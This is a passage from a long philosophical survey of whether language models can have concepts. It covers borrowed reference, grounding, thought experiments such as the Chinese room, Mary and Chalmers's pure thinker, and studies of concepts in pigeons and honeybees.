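The philosophers Laura and François Schroeter propose that people share a concept when they treat a word as the same word that others use. Someone who first hears of an architectural genre called "prairie style" gets a concept of it from the phrase, and takes for granted that later uses of the phrase concern the same genre. Similarly, the chatbot would connect a patient's word "shingles" with its stored information about shingles without first checking whether the patient means the same disease, unless the patient seemed to be using the word oddly.

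The last explanation comes from Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, who hold that a concept is about whatever the thinker uses it to keep track of. A person who cannot recognize the call of a curlew can keep track of curlews by listening to a friend who can. Fodor compared relying on experts to using a scientific instrument. A chatbot could have an internal symbol that becomes active when patients say they have headaches. Patients who say this usually do have headaches, so the symbol would keep track of headaches. It would not need to be perfectly accurate, because people make mistakes too.

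The symbol also tracks the typed word "headache", and does so more closely than it tracks headaches. This is Davidson's problem of which of its many causes a thought is about. Butlin's account of function offers an answer, because the chatbot's job is to help people with headaches. If a patient types "headache" by mistake, a response suited to headaches fails at that job. The same response might succeed for a system whose only job is to continue the conversation plausibly.

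None of this gives a chatbot experience of headaches. Burge's patient knew little medical theory but had aching joints, whereas a medical chatbot might have excellent textbook knowledge but no experience of pain. Butlin replied that people with very different information about something can still share a concept of it. He allowed that a chatbot could not have the concepts RED and PAIN if some concepts require having had the experience, as some philosophers conclude from the case of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colours. It might then also be unable to have related concepts such as RASH and ARTHRITIS. But he doubted that any concepts require experience, and thought that even if some do, a chatbot could have another concept of red that would be enough for understanding the word.

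### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply similar ideas to the chatbots that appeared after Butlin wrote. They ask how a model's vectors could be about anything without a person to interpret them. Researchers have used "grounding" for the connections words have with sensations, other words, conversation partners and stores of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect one representation with another, and that at some point a representation must connect with the thing it represents.

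Theories of mental content offer two conditions for a state to represent a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state for carrying that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, for example, and natural selection favoured them because they did. This history makes error possible, because a neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed to do what it was selected to do.

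A language model could meet the first condition because people write about what they encounter, so their text carries information about rain and rivers as well as about words. It could meet the second through further training on human ratings. Suppose raters prefer the answer that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain to the answer that it boils at a higher one. Training then strengthens the internal states that helped produce the preferred answer. If those states helped because they carried information about water, carrying that information becomes their function.

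In a 2026 blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively add that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model learning to predict moves in a board game may come to track the board, because this helps it predict the next move. They also argue that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that takes images as input may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected states for carrying information about the things pictured.

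Grindrod objects that further training seems too small a part of a model's history to determine whether its states are about the world, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it. He also points out that a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. The objection that further training is marginal is somewhat weaker now that developers rely on it more. A model's states could also get their content from something other than what makes the model impressive.

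Human ratings are more awkward because they depend on what raters believe. Training on them may select states for carrying information about raters' opinions, which differ from the facts when the raters are wrong. The problem is smaller when an automatic check can replace opinion, as it can for PRIME NUMBER. For example, a program that divides 91 by 7 will mark "91 is prime" as wrong even if raters believe it.

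### Identical models with different histories

Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that nobody can defend a line between base models and chatbots. He imagines a base model so good at conversation that further training changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the base model, but on Butlin's view, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's, only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard considers it absurd that, if people downloaded copies of both from a website, some copies would refer to things and others would not, although nobody could find any difference between them.

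Social externalists are used to such results. The two speakers in Putnam's story are alike inside but refer to different liquids, and a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from. Søgaard's example is even harder to accept than Twin Earth, because the extra history is training that had no effect. A defender could compare this training to natural selection that preserves a trait because it already works. If the model's states had led to bad answers, the raters' scores would have changed those states, so the training tested them and kept them. This reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend on whether a model was given tests it would have passed.

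Søgaard also classifies the positions in the debate. He asks whether models have inferential content, which comes from relations among words, and whether they have referential content, which concerns things in the world. He then asks what the referential content comes from and whether only chatbots have it. These questions allow 16 combinations of answers. He finds that people have defended five of them, and he adds a sixth.

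| View | Inferential content | Referential content |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because relations among a model's states match relations among things |
| Reference through history | Yes | Yes, because the words come from people who used them to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
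| Mixed | Yes | Yes, through both structure and history |

Søgaard places Bender and Koller, among others, in the first row, though he suspects that they would accept the view in the second if pressed. Piantadosi and Hill hold that second view. Mandelkern and Linzen belong in the fourth row. Butlin belongs in the fifth, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, although the 2026 post no longer fits there neatly.

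Søgaard defends the mixed view because he thinks history alone would make reference too easy. A model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same historical connection to people's words as a good model. He also describes two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has learned to associate doors with slamming, while the other associates them only with Benny. Both were trained on the same text, so their history gives us no reason to say that the first understands better. Søgaard suggests that history is the more natural explanation for names, and internal structure for colours. His examples are a stronger objection to using history to explain understanding than to using it to explain reference. For example, a child who repeats "Napoleon" without knowing whether it is a person or a cake may still have said Napoleon's name.

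### Whether reference requires intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen set aside understanding and ask only whether a model's words refer. They compare a model with ants and with a student named Luke. The ants, crawling in the sand, happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they have not said anything. Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads the same sentence in a short article and sends it in a message. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, and it is all Luke has ever heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano. His one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so it cannot explain why he refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that he does so because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They argue that whether a model's words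 refer also depends on whether it belongs to such a community, but they do not claim to have settled whether it does.

An obvious reason for doubt is that Luke intends to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker in a chain, required this intention. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require such an intention, but say it must be very undemanding, because children use names successfully without thinking about language communities. They leave open whether models have such intentions.

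Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models do not get content from a language community, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. They think what she said is false because she meant the animal, and her intention settles the meaning even when all her listeners take her to mean something else. They extend the point to unambiguous words, arguing that any string of letters could mean something different in some possible language, so a speaker's attitudes must settle which language she is speaking.

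The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be implicit. Sita has one because her concept of the animal, and not her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she said "bat". They give several reasons why a model cannot have even an implicit intention. One is that a model encodes the letters "bat" in the same vector whatever they mean. That is true only of the vector the model starts with. Attention then adjusts it to the context, so "bat" gets a different vector in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. Another reason is that the same type of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they encode language. But a neuron's signal does not indicate what it encodes either. If a model had a state that represented the animal, and this state explained its choice of the word, it would seem to have an implicit intention in their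 sense. They think that training to predict tokens cannot produce such a state, but Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute this.

Millière and Buckner report three proposals by other philosophers who try to explain borrowed reference without the intention. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to reproduce patterns of human use, which keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Pepp (2025) holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference, citing cases of involuntary reference and children's speech. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare models to libraries and copying machines, whose products have meaning because the originals did.

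Kripke's aardvark example shows that something has to distinguish continuing to use a name from giving it a new bearer. An intention can do this, but the example doesn't show that nothing else can, so it doesn't refute Koch. Gareth Evans argued that intentions don't do it reliably. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to follow existing use but mistakenly applied the name to the island, and people now use it to refer to the island. Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who deal with the thing itself and can add information about it, from consumers, who rely on what producers have passed on. Grindrod thinks that language models are only ever consumers, as we all are with names of people who died long ago. Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

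Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning, but only because the machine preserves what the author wrote, whereas a model writes new sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that produces exactly the same text as ours but means something very different by it. A model trained on that text would have the same weights and give the same answers, so what the words mean makes no difference to how it works. A social externalist can reply that Putnam's speaker would also have the same thoughts running through her head if her rivers contained XYZ. The parallel is only partial, because a child who grew up among people who used "dog" for trees would notice and learn to use it for trees, while the model would not be affected by any difference that left the text unchanged.

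New names are a problem for any theory on which models only pass on reference. A chatbot can draw a figure out of typed characters and give its parts names that no earlier speaker has used for them. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald respond by appealing to interpretationism, on which a model has intentions if attributing them best explains its behavior. Pepp suggests instead that a model may have a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions. If either response is right, some of a model's words refer because of what goes on in the model. If both are wrong, a model may be able to refer to Napoleon but not to the figure it has just drawn.

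### From a word that refers to a concept

Even if a model's word "water" refers to water, the model may not have the concept WATER. Similarly, a photocopier has no concepts, even though the words on the pages it copies refer. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that inherited histories may explain how a model's words are connected with earlier human uses, but finds that this leaves something underdescribed.

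Burge's patient could borrow the concept ARTHRITIS because he already had beliefs and could reason with the concept once he had it. His language community determined which disease his thoughts were about, but it did not give him the ability to think. Butlin similarly claimed that if chatbots have concepts, the meanings of words can help to determine what those concepts are about, and he argued separately that chatbots could recombine their representations. So borrowed reference can supply content only to a state that is already the right kind of state to be a concept.

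Given that condition, borrowed reference helps most with WATER. A model trained on text from Twin Earth might be identical to one trained on text from Earth, yet each could refer to the liquid its writers drank. This answers the complaint that no amount of inference can distinguish H2O from XYZ, in the same way for models as for people. A model can borrow reference for RED too, but whether this is enough for the concept depends on what experience contributes. Borrowing helps least with PRIME NUMBER, since a system can do the divisions itself. Deference still matters if a model calls 91 prime. If it accepts correction from others, as Burge's patient did, that is a further reason to say that it shares our concept and has made a mistake.

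Models differ most from human borrowers in that they borrow everything. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches has still seen trees, and a reader of ancient history has met people. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on human intermediaries sets it apart from living things, but they do not think it prevents reference. Putnam's and Burge's examples do not show that a thinker could borrow all its concepts, because their speakers each borrow one concept and have many others that they did not borrow. Davidson could accept all of these examples and still insist that a thinker must get some concepts from its own dealings with the world. To answer him, a defender of borrowed reference has to explain why a thinker who can borrow any one concept could also borrow all of them.

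## Thought experiments about thinkers without senses

Philosophers have had to imagine a person without senses to consider whether someone could think with words alone, because no suitable real person exists. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense, including the bodily senses, since birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. Even Helen Keller, a common example in these debates, had several working senses.

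### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle described the best-known imaginary case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was criticizing a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it had stored information about what normally happens in restaurants.

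Searle imagines doing a computer program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify every symbol by its shape and tell him which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand the story either, and that no program is enough by itself to give a system intentionality.

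Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But a process inside a person can have abilities the person knows nothing about. For example, people's visual systems estimate distances by comparing the images from the two eyes, and most people couldn't say how. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that the memorized system lacks understanding. But he is right that the critics' reply gives no positive reason to think the system does understand.

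Other critics propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and movable limbs. Searle replies that he could do this computer's work too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know that and would understand no more than before. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that a program could simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He imagines himself opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. This is the closest he comes to discussing a neural network.

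The Chinese room is therefore not an argument that concepts require senses. If it succeeds, it counts against a robot with cameras as much as against a text-only chatbot, and against either having the concept PRIME NUMBER as much as the concept RED. Searle thinks the program lacks understanding because it lacks the causal powers of the brain, which he believes some other material might also have.

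### A learner with only a dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's argument against pure symbol manipulation but thought that senses could supply what was missing. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols that the learner can't read. The task is difficult but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient languages. Harnad points out that those people already had a language and knew the world that the texts described. He then imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, which he thinks is impossible. He compares this learner to a machine that has only symbols.

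His solution is to connect some of the symbols with perception. Seeing horses leaves the viewer with "iconic" representations, which preserve the shapes that horses cast on the retina and let the viewer judge how alike two horses look. The viewer learns from these which features distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and the word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Once a learner has enough words of this kind, they can learn the rest from definitions. For example, someone who has HORSE and YOUNG could learn FOAL from a sentence that defines it.

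A dictionary is a poor substitute for the text used to train a language model. It defines "seven" but contains hardly any sums, whereas a large collection of text contains many, which form a distinctive pattern. A learner whose symbols combined exactly as numerals do would have something very like arithmetic, whatever the symbols looked like. The reply is much less convincing for the concept RED, because the patterns in text don't convey how red looks.

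Harnad also wanted the meanings of a system's symbols to be intrinsic to the system, independent of what the symbols mean to people. A social externalist can object that this requirement is too strong, since people also depend on one another for what many of their words refer to.

### The octopus

Piantadosi and Hill were answering Bender and Koller, who applied the worry to language models in 2020. The blog post *To Dissect an Octopus* describes their thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. It has never seen anything the messages describe. One day it cuts B off and answers A in B's place. A may not notice at first. But then A builds a catapult for coconuts and asks what B thinks of the design, or asks for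 help because an angry bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will have nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail in a way somebody could observe, whereas Searle assumed that his answers from the Chinese room would be perfect. They tried similar requests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave poor advice about bears and got simple sums wrong. They expected that no system trained purely as a language model could do simple arithmetic, but GPT-3 soon answered the sums correctly and, after some work on the prompts, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

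Bender responded that the story was only meant to show what a model's input leaves out. *To Dissect an Octopus* agrees, and adds that recalling official advice on bears is not the same as thinking of a way to escape one. But if success on the imagined tasks isn't evidence of understanding, the predicted failure isn't strong evidence against it either. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) objects that the octopus just lacks some crucial information, and that this doesn't make such models incapable of understanding in general. The octopus has read the letters of only two people, who may never have mentioned bears, while a model's training text includes what many people have written about them.

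Without the prediction, Bender and Koller's case depends on their definition of meaning. They define it as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system given only form cannot learn this relation. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing on some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not on others. A supporter of conceptual role semantics would reject the definition, and a social externalist would say that the words already have the relation when the system receives them.

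### Putnam's conversing machine

Hilary Putnam considered a similar machine in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). It plays Turing's game so well that nobody can tell its conversation from a person's, but it has no sense organs and can't do anything except produce text. Putnam asks whether its word "apple" refers to apples. He thinks we have no more reason to say it does than to say that an ant has drawn Winston Churchill because its trail in the sand happens to look like him. The machine can't perceive an apple and then say "I see an apple", or say "I'm going to buy some apples" and then buy them. Two of these machines could keep talking to each other in the same way even if the rest of the world disappeared.

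This may seem surprising, since Putnam also argued that speakers can refer to beeches without being able to recognize one. He noticed that the machine is indirectly connected to apples, because its programmers had seen some, but he thought this connection was too weak. The same machine could have existed in a world without apples, and if all the apples vanished tomorrow, it would still produce the same sentences about apples.

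Neither point is decisive. People who had not heard that a species was extinct could go on talking about it as before, and their words would still refer to it. A language model is also more closely connected to apples than Putnam's machine is, because thousands of writers who had dealt with apples shaped how it uses the word. If apples had been blue, most of those writers would have said so, and the model would too. Putnam's stronger point is that the machine can't connect any of its words to perception or action, whereas people who talk about an extinct animal can perceive and act on many other things. But the machine is a counterexample to borrowed reference only if speakers need some perceptual contact with the world before they can borrow the reference of any word.

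### The floating man and the pure thinker

The oldest case in favour comes from the eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). He imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna was sure that the man would affirm his own existence, but not the existence of his limbs or anything else. On the usual reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Later writers, including Matthew of Aquasparta, used the case to argue that self-awareness doesn't depend on knowledge from the senses.

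The floating man still has senses. He could see if someone removed the covering, and he may feel the position of his limbs or call up mental images. The case therefore suggests that a person can think while their senses are idle, but thinking may still require having them.

Chalmers changes the case to close this gap. His "pure thinker" has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. He uses it to argue against the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. The thesis could be true of human beings and false of other thinkers. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas held just this combination, since they thought that human thought depends on the senses but that angels can think without any. Because the question about machines concerns all possible thinkers, one possible exception is enough to refute the general thesis. Chalmers argues for it as follows:

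1. We can conceive of a pure thinker. To keep the case simple, suppose that it thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If something seems conceivable, it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to think either that it isn't really conceivable or that it is impossible anyway.
3. None of the candidate defeaters succeeds.
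4. So a pure thinker is possible, and thinking doesn't require the capacity to sense.

The second step needs its exception because something conceivable can still be impossible. Before modern chemistry, people could have conceived of water that contained no hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H2O. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves sensing. A machine that seemed to think without senses would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our idea of thinking is so closely tied to how humans do it, and says that schminking would in many ways be as good as thinking. He also knows of no persuasive candidate for the hidden nature.

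Concept empiricism could supply an argument that thinkers without senses lack concepts. Its strong form holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation, and its weak form holds that some concepts do. Barsalou and Prinz defend the strong form for human beings. Chalmers says the weak form is widely accepted for concepts such as RED, but he thinks the strong form is much less plausible for concepts such as TWO. He reads the psychological evidence as showing that human thought uses both representations tied to a particular sense and representations tied to none, with the second kind clearly favoured for mathematics. Even if every human concept had a sensory basis, this would do little to show that the concepts of every other kind of thinker must have one too.

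Chalmers treats externalism and embodiment in the same way. Strong externalism holds that all thought depends partly on relations to the environment. Putnam's Twin Earth argument makes this plausible for WATER but has no obvious counterpart for PLUS. Burge's argument shows that a person can have even the concept TWO by deferring to others, but it doesn't show that everyone who has the concept must defer. Theories of embodied thought could rule out a pure thinker only if all thinking involved the body or bodily action. Chalmers cites recent reviews that support this for some thinking but not all. Arithmetic may require mental acts such as carrying a digit, but these don't obviously require limbs.

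This is a good case against the defeaters Chalmers considers, but his treatment of externalism is incomplete. Davidson's triangulation argument ties thought to the environment for a different reason than Putnam's and Burge's examples do, and Davidson did not exempt arithmetic. Pointing out that those examples don't extend to PLUS does not answer his argument.

An opponent can also question the first step. When people try to imagine a pure thinker proving a theorem, they probably imagine something like their own silent reasoning, which uses words they have heard and numerals they have seen. Adding that the thinker has never seen or heard anything doesn't guarantee that the result makes sense. Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive and presents them partly as a challenge to opponents to say what the thinker is missing when it judges that one plus one is two.

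His conclusion is only that a thinker without senses could exist. This undermines the argument that a model doesn't think just because it lacks senses, but a model might fail to think for many other reasons. To credit an existing model with the concept PRIME NUMBER, one would still have to show that its processing meets the conditions for having that concept. In his slides for a debate at New York University, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. He thinks the models of the time might do the first but not the second. Asked whether they really understand, he answers "mu", a Zen term for declining to say yes or no, because he thinks the question at some point becomes one about words.

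### What a thinker without senses could think about

A language model also differs from a pure thinker because it receives and produces text. Chalmers therefore imagines a second being, a "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. Its words arrive in some discrete form, like tokens, rather than as sounds or shapes on a page. The table shows what he allows each being.

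| Concepts | Pure thinker | Thinker that can also converse |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME NUMBER, AND, EXIST | Yes | Yes |
| I, THINK, CAUSE, TRUTH | Yes | Yes |
| WATER, BARACK OBAMA | Only descriptions, such as "the stuff with these features" | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| RED, PAINFUL, LOUD | In part, through their structure | In part, through their structure and through deference |
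| WALKING, DANCING | In part, as a theory of certain movements | In part, with help from what others say |
| SPACE | A mathematical version | Arguably also incomplete |
| THIS and THAT | At most for its own thoughts | Also for the text it receives |

Chalmers uses "structure" to mean what logic, mathematics and causal relations can capture. A pure thinker could suppose that there are three quantities related by a certain law, or that something outside it causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it might develop a small science of its thoughts and their causes. It could also represent how colours relate to one another, as points in an abstract space. It could not think about Obama himself, because nothing would connect it with him. It could at most form a description that happened to fit him.

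This changes if the second thinker can converse. Someone might tell it that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president of the United States from 2009. It could then use the name and think about him, much as newspaper readers do. It could get the concept WATER in the same way. It could also learn about Obama and water, by trusting testimony or by working out what sort of world would produce the messages it receives.

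Chalmers's view offers an answer to the problem that a text-only system would have to borrow all its concepts. On this view, a thinker could think about numbers, logic, causation and itself before anyone told it anything, and could use these basic concepts to make sense of those it later borrowed. It might think of water as the stuff that causes people to write certain things. The answer works only for a system that already has these basic concepts, so it depends on the disputed case of the pure thinker. A language model also learns arithmetic from the same text as everything else, so its basic concepts, if it has any, would not come before the others. For the answer to work, their content would only need to be independent of other people.

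### Mary and the concept RED

For RED, the most useful thought experiment is one the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson used the case to argue that some facts are not physical. His later paper *Mind and Illusion* contrasts colour with boiling. Someone who learns how heated water molecules move fast enough to escape has learned about boiling, but working out from physical information what it is like to see red seems quite different.

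Many philosophers who think that all facts are physical explain Mary's progress by saying that she gains a phenomenal concept. *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (Ball 2009) defines this as a concept that refers to a quality of a certain type of experience, or to a property that the experience presents, and that a human being can normally have only after having had an experience of that type. With her new concept, Mary can think new thoughts about facts she already knew, much as someone who knows that Mark Twain was a writer can later learn that Samuel Clemens was.

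A variant by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin makes the proposal more attractive. Marianna, who has the same past as Mary, first goes into a room with unlabelled splashes of coloured paint on the walls. She can look at one and ask herself whether this is what it is like to see red. Mary, still in her black-and-white room, seems unable even to ask this.

Ball argues that there are no phenomenal concepts. He starts from the view that a person has a concept if she can use it in her thoughts, even if her conception of the thing is poor. Putnam could therefore have had the concepts BEECH and ELM despite his poor conception of the trees. Mary has read about red, talks about it with other scientists and believes that ripe tomatoes are red. If "red" expresses the concept RED, and people can share that concept through language, Mary has it before she leaves the room. Having RED therefore doesn't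 require having seen red, so it is not a phenomenal concept. By the same reasoning, a text-only system could have RED if it can think and shares words with people in the right way.

Defenders of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" expresses two concepts. Mary has an ordinary one while she is in the room, and she gets the phenomenal one when she sees the colour. This reply fits Marianna's question well, but it complicates everyday talk. Suppose Mary, still in her room, says that seeing red is a conscious experience, and a colleague outside agrees. If the colleague is using the phenomenal concept, the two seem to have agreed on the same thought but have not. If the colleague is using the ordinary concept, then people who can see have two concepts for one word and switch between them without noticing. Neither result is impossible, but people can usually tell when they switch between two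 ways of thinking about the same thing.

Torin Alter proposes instead that Mary already has the concept RED in her room but masters it only when she sees the colour. Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that this proposal fails too, and that general features of mastery suggest no appeal to mastery could succeed. Chalmers takes a similar view to Alter's, saying that Mary, like the thinker that can converse, possesses RED without fully understanding it. If that is right, the dispute over whether a text-only system could have RED is partly about how much understanding is needed to have a concept. Those who side with Ball still need to say what Mary gains when she sees red. One suggestion is that she gains a representation of red that isn't a concept, like the one an animal might have when it sees a ripe fruit.

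Even if RED is a phenomenal concept, it doesn't follow directly that a machine could not have it. Ball's definition covers only human beings in normal circumstances, because some defenders allow that surgery could produce a phenomenal concept, or that Martians might be born with one. Someone who relied on this exception would have to explain how training on text could put a machine in a similar state. Mary is also much better placed than a text-only system, because she sees black, white and grey and can think of red as another quality of that kind. The system has no visual quality to start from.

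Chalmers suggests that if Mary were a perfect reasoner, her knowledge of the physical facts might already let her answer every question about colour that she could answer after seeing red. If so, no written test could reveal whether a text-only system has the part of the concept RED that Mary gains by seeing red.

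## Studies of animals and infants, and the discrimination account

Animals and young infants have senses but no language, the opposite of the thinkers that Chalmers imagined. Researchers can also test them, because they are real. If any of them have concepts, Davidson, Dummett and Brandom are wrong to claim that only language users do.

Many philosophers who think animals have concepts hold some version of a discrimination account. On this account, having a concept is at least partly being able to tell its instances from other things, and to be right or wrong in doing so. An animal that has learned to respond to one particular tone or coloured disc provides little evidence of this ability, because the instances of a concept like "tree" or "cat" differ from one another. Experimenters have therefore tested whether animals can apply what they have learned to new examples.

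### Pigeons and pictures of water

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, taught 11 pigeons to sort colour slides. Four birds looked for trees, three for water, and four for a particular woman, whom a photographer had followed on and off for about a year. Each daily session had 80 slides, about half showing the target. Pecking a key while the target was on the screen sometimes brought food. Pecking it during any other slide brought none and could keep that slide on the screen longer.

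The water pictures ranged from aerial views of the Atlantic to small, half-hidden puddles. Many of the pictures without water were shiny, smooth or blue, and pictures of snow and ice counted as "not water" unless they also contained liquid water. After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions with slides the birds had never seen. They scored each bird by the chance that it pecked faster at a picture with the target than at one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Typical scores averaged about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. The birds did clearly better than guessing in 103 of 108 sessions.

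No simple visual rule seems to explain this. The birds treated a picture of celery as one without a tree, although celery is green and leafy. Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any feature that all the tree pictures shared, and concluded that it is easier to describe the birds' behaviour by what the pictures showed than by how they looked. Nine of the 11 birds did little better than guessing on a set of slides that the researchers themselves found hard, so the birds and the people apparently had trouble with much the same pictures.

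The three birds may still have lacked the concept WATER. Pigeons can learn to sort pictures of almost any kind. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (2022) lists birds that learned to tell cubist from impressionist paintings, and images of malignant breast tissue from benign ones. Nobody would conclude from this that a pigeon has the concept MALIGNANT. Later experiments with composite pictures also suggest that pigeons tend to solve such problems using a few visual features. The 1976 experiment did not require the birds to connect a picture of a lake with the water they drank.

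### When sorting is evidence of a concept

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser argued in 1991 that recognizing a thing is different from having a concept of it. In their example, ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, a chemical that decaying bodies give off. If an experimenter dabs some on a living ant, its nestmates carry it out too, even while it struggles, so the behavior doesn't show that ants have the concept DEAD.

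Allen and Hauser wanted evidence of two abilities that the ants lack. An animal with the concept DEAD should be able to reach the same conclusion from different kinds of input and use it in different kinds of behaviour. It should also be able to change what it treats as evidence. They suggested playing a monkey the recorded calls of her infant after the infant had died. Normally the call is excellent evidence that the infant is alive and nearby, but a mother who had the concept and knew her infant had died should no longer treat it that way.

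The pigeons met the first requirement only for photographs. The second requirement is hard to test by rewarding pecks. If a pigeon learned to stop pecking at smooth blue surfaces, it would have stopped taking them as a sign of food, but its pecking would not show whether it had also stopped taking them as a sign of water.

Hans-Johann Glock, another philosopher who defends animal concepts, argues that concepts require discriminations that we can assess as correct or incorrect. This requirement is meant to exclude the thermometer with a loudspeaker but include animals that classify things and sometimes get them wrong. An obvious difficulty is that the standard of correctness may come from people rather than from the animal. Davidson said of his trained octopus that only its trainers had an idea of which shapes were alike, and in the pigeon experiment the photographer likewise decided what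 counted as water.

An animal's own needs can supply a standard that doesn't depend on any trainer. A bird that digs for a worm and finds only sand has failed at something that matters to it. Allen later proposed that an animal must not only be able to fail but also be able to detect some of its own mistakes and learn from them to discriminate better. This is close to the sensitivity to error that Davidson's argument supports, and it doesn't require the animal to have thoughts about beliefs.

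### Honeybees and sameness

Unlike RED and WATER, which apply to things one at a time, sameness is a relation between things, and it has no characteristic look. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews an experiment that Giurfa and four colleagues published in 2001. A bee flew past a sample, such as a yellow disc, at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze, and then chose between a yellow disc and a blue one. It found sugar water only behind the disc that matched the sample. The sample alternated between the two colours, and the reward changed sides at random.

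After 60 such trials, the bees saw vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings for the first time, and mostly chose the grating that matched the sample. Other bees learned to choose whichever stimulus did not match. Bees trained on smells could apply the rule to colours. The bees chose correctly about 75 percent of the time, according to *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018). In a later experiment, bees matched patterns by the number of items in them, even when the colours, shapes and arrangement changed. They managed this with two and three items but sometimes failed with four.

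Critics suggested that the bees were only showing flower constancy, the habit of returning to one kind of flower for as long as it provides food. Giurfa answers that this habit depends on reward, and the sample at the entrance never provided any. Flower constancy would also make bees worse at learning to choose the stimulus that differs. He adds that ordinary association can't explain success with new stimuli, because an animal's associations with yellow give it no information about gratings.

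A simpler explanation survives these replies. Cope and colleagues built a network based on the known wiring of the bee brain, and it reproduces the bees' results in the following way:

1. Certain cells respond less strongly to a stimulus the second time it appears. In real bees the drop can be as much as half.
2. A second group of cells fires only when the first group is very active, so it fires for a stimulus that the bee has not just seen.
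3. Reward changes how strongly the second group holds the bee back from approaching. If sugar is always behind the match, novelty comes to hold the bee back more. If it is always behind the non-match, novelty comes to hold the bee back less.

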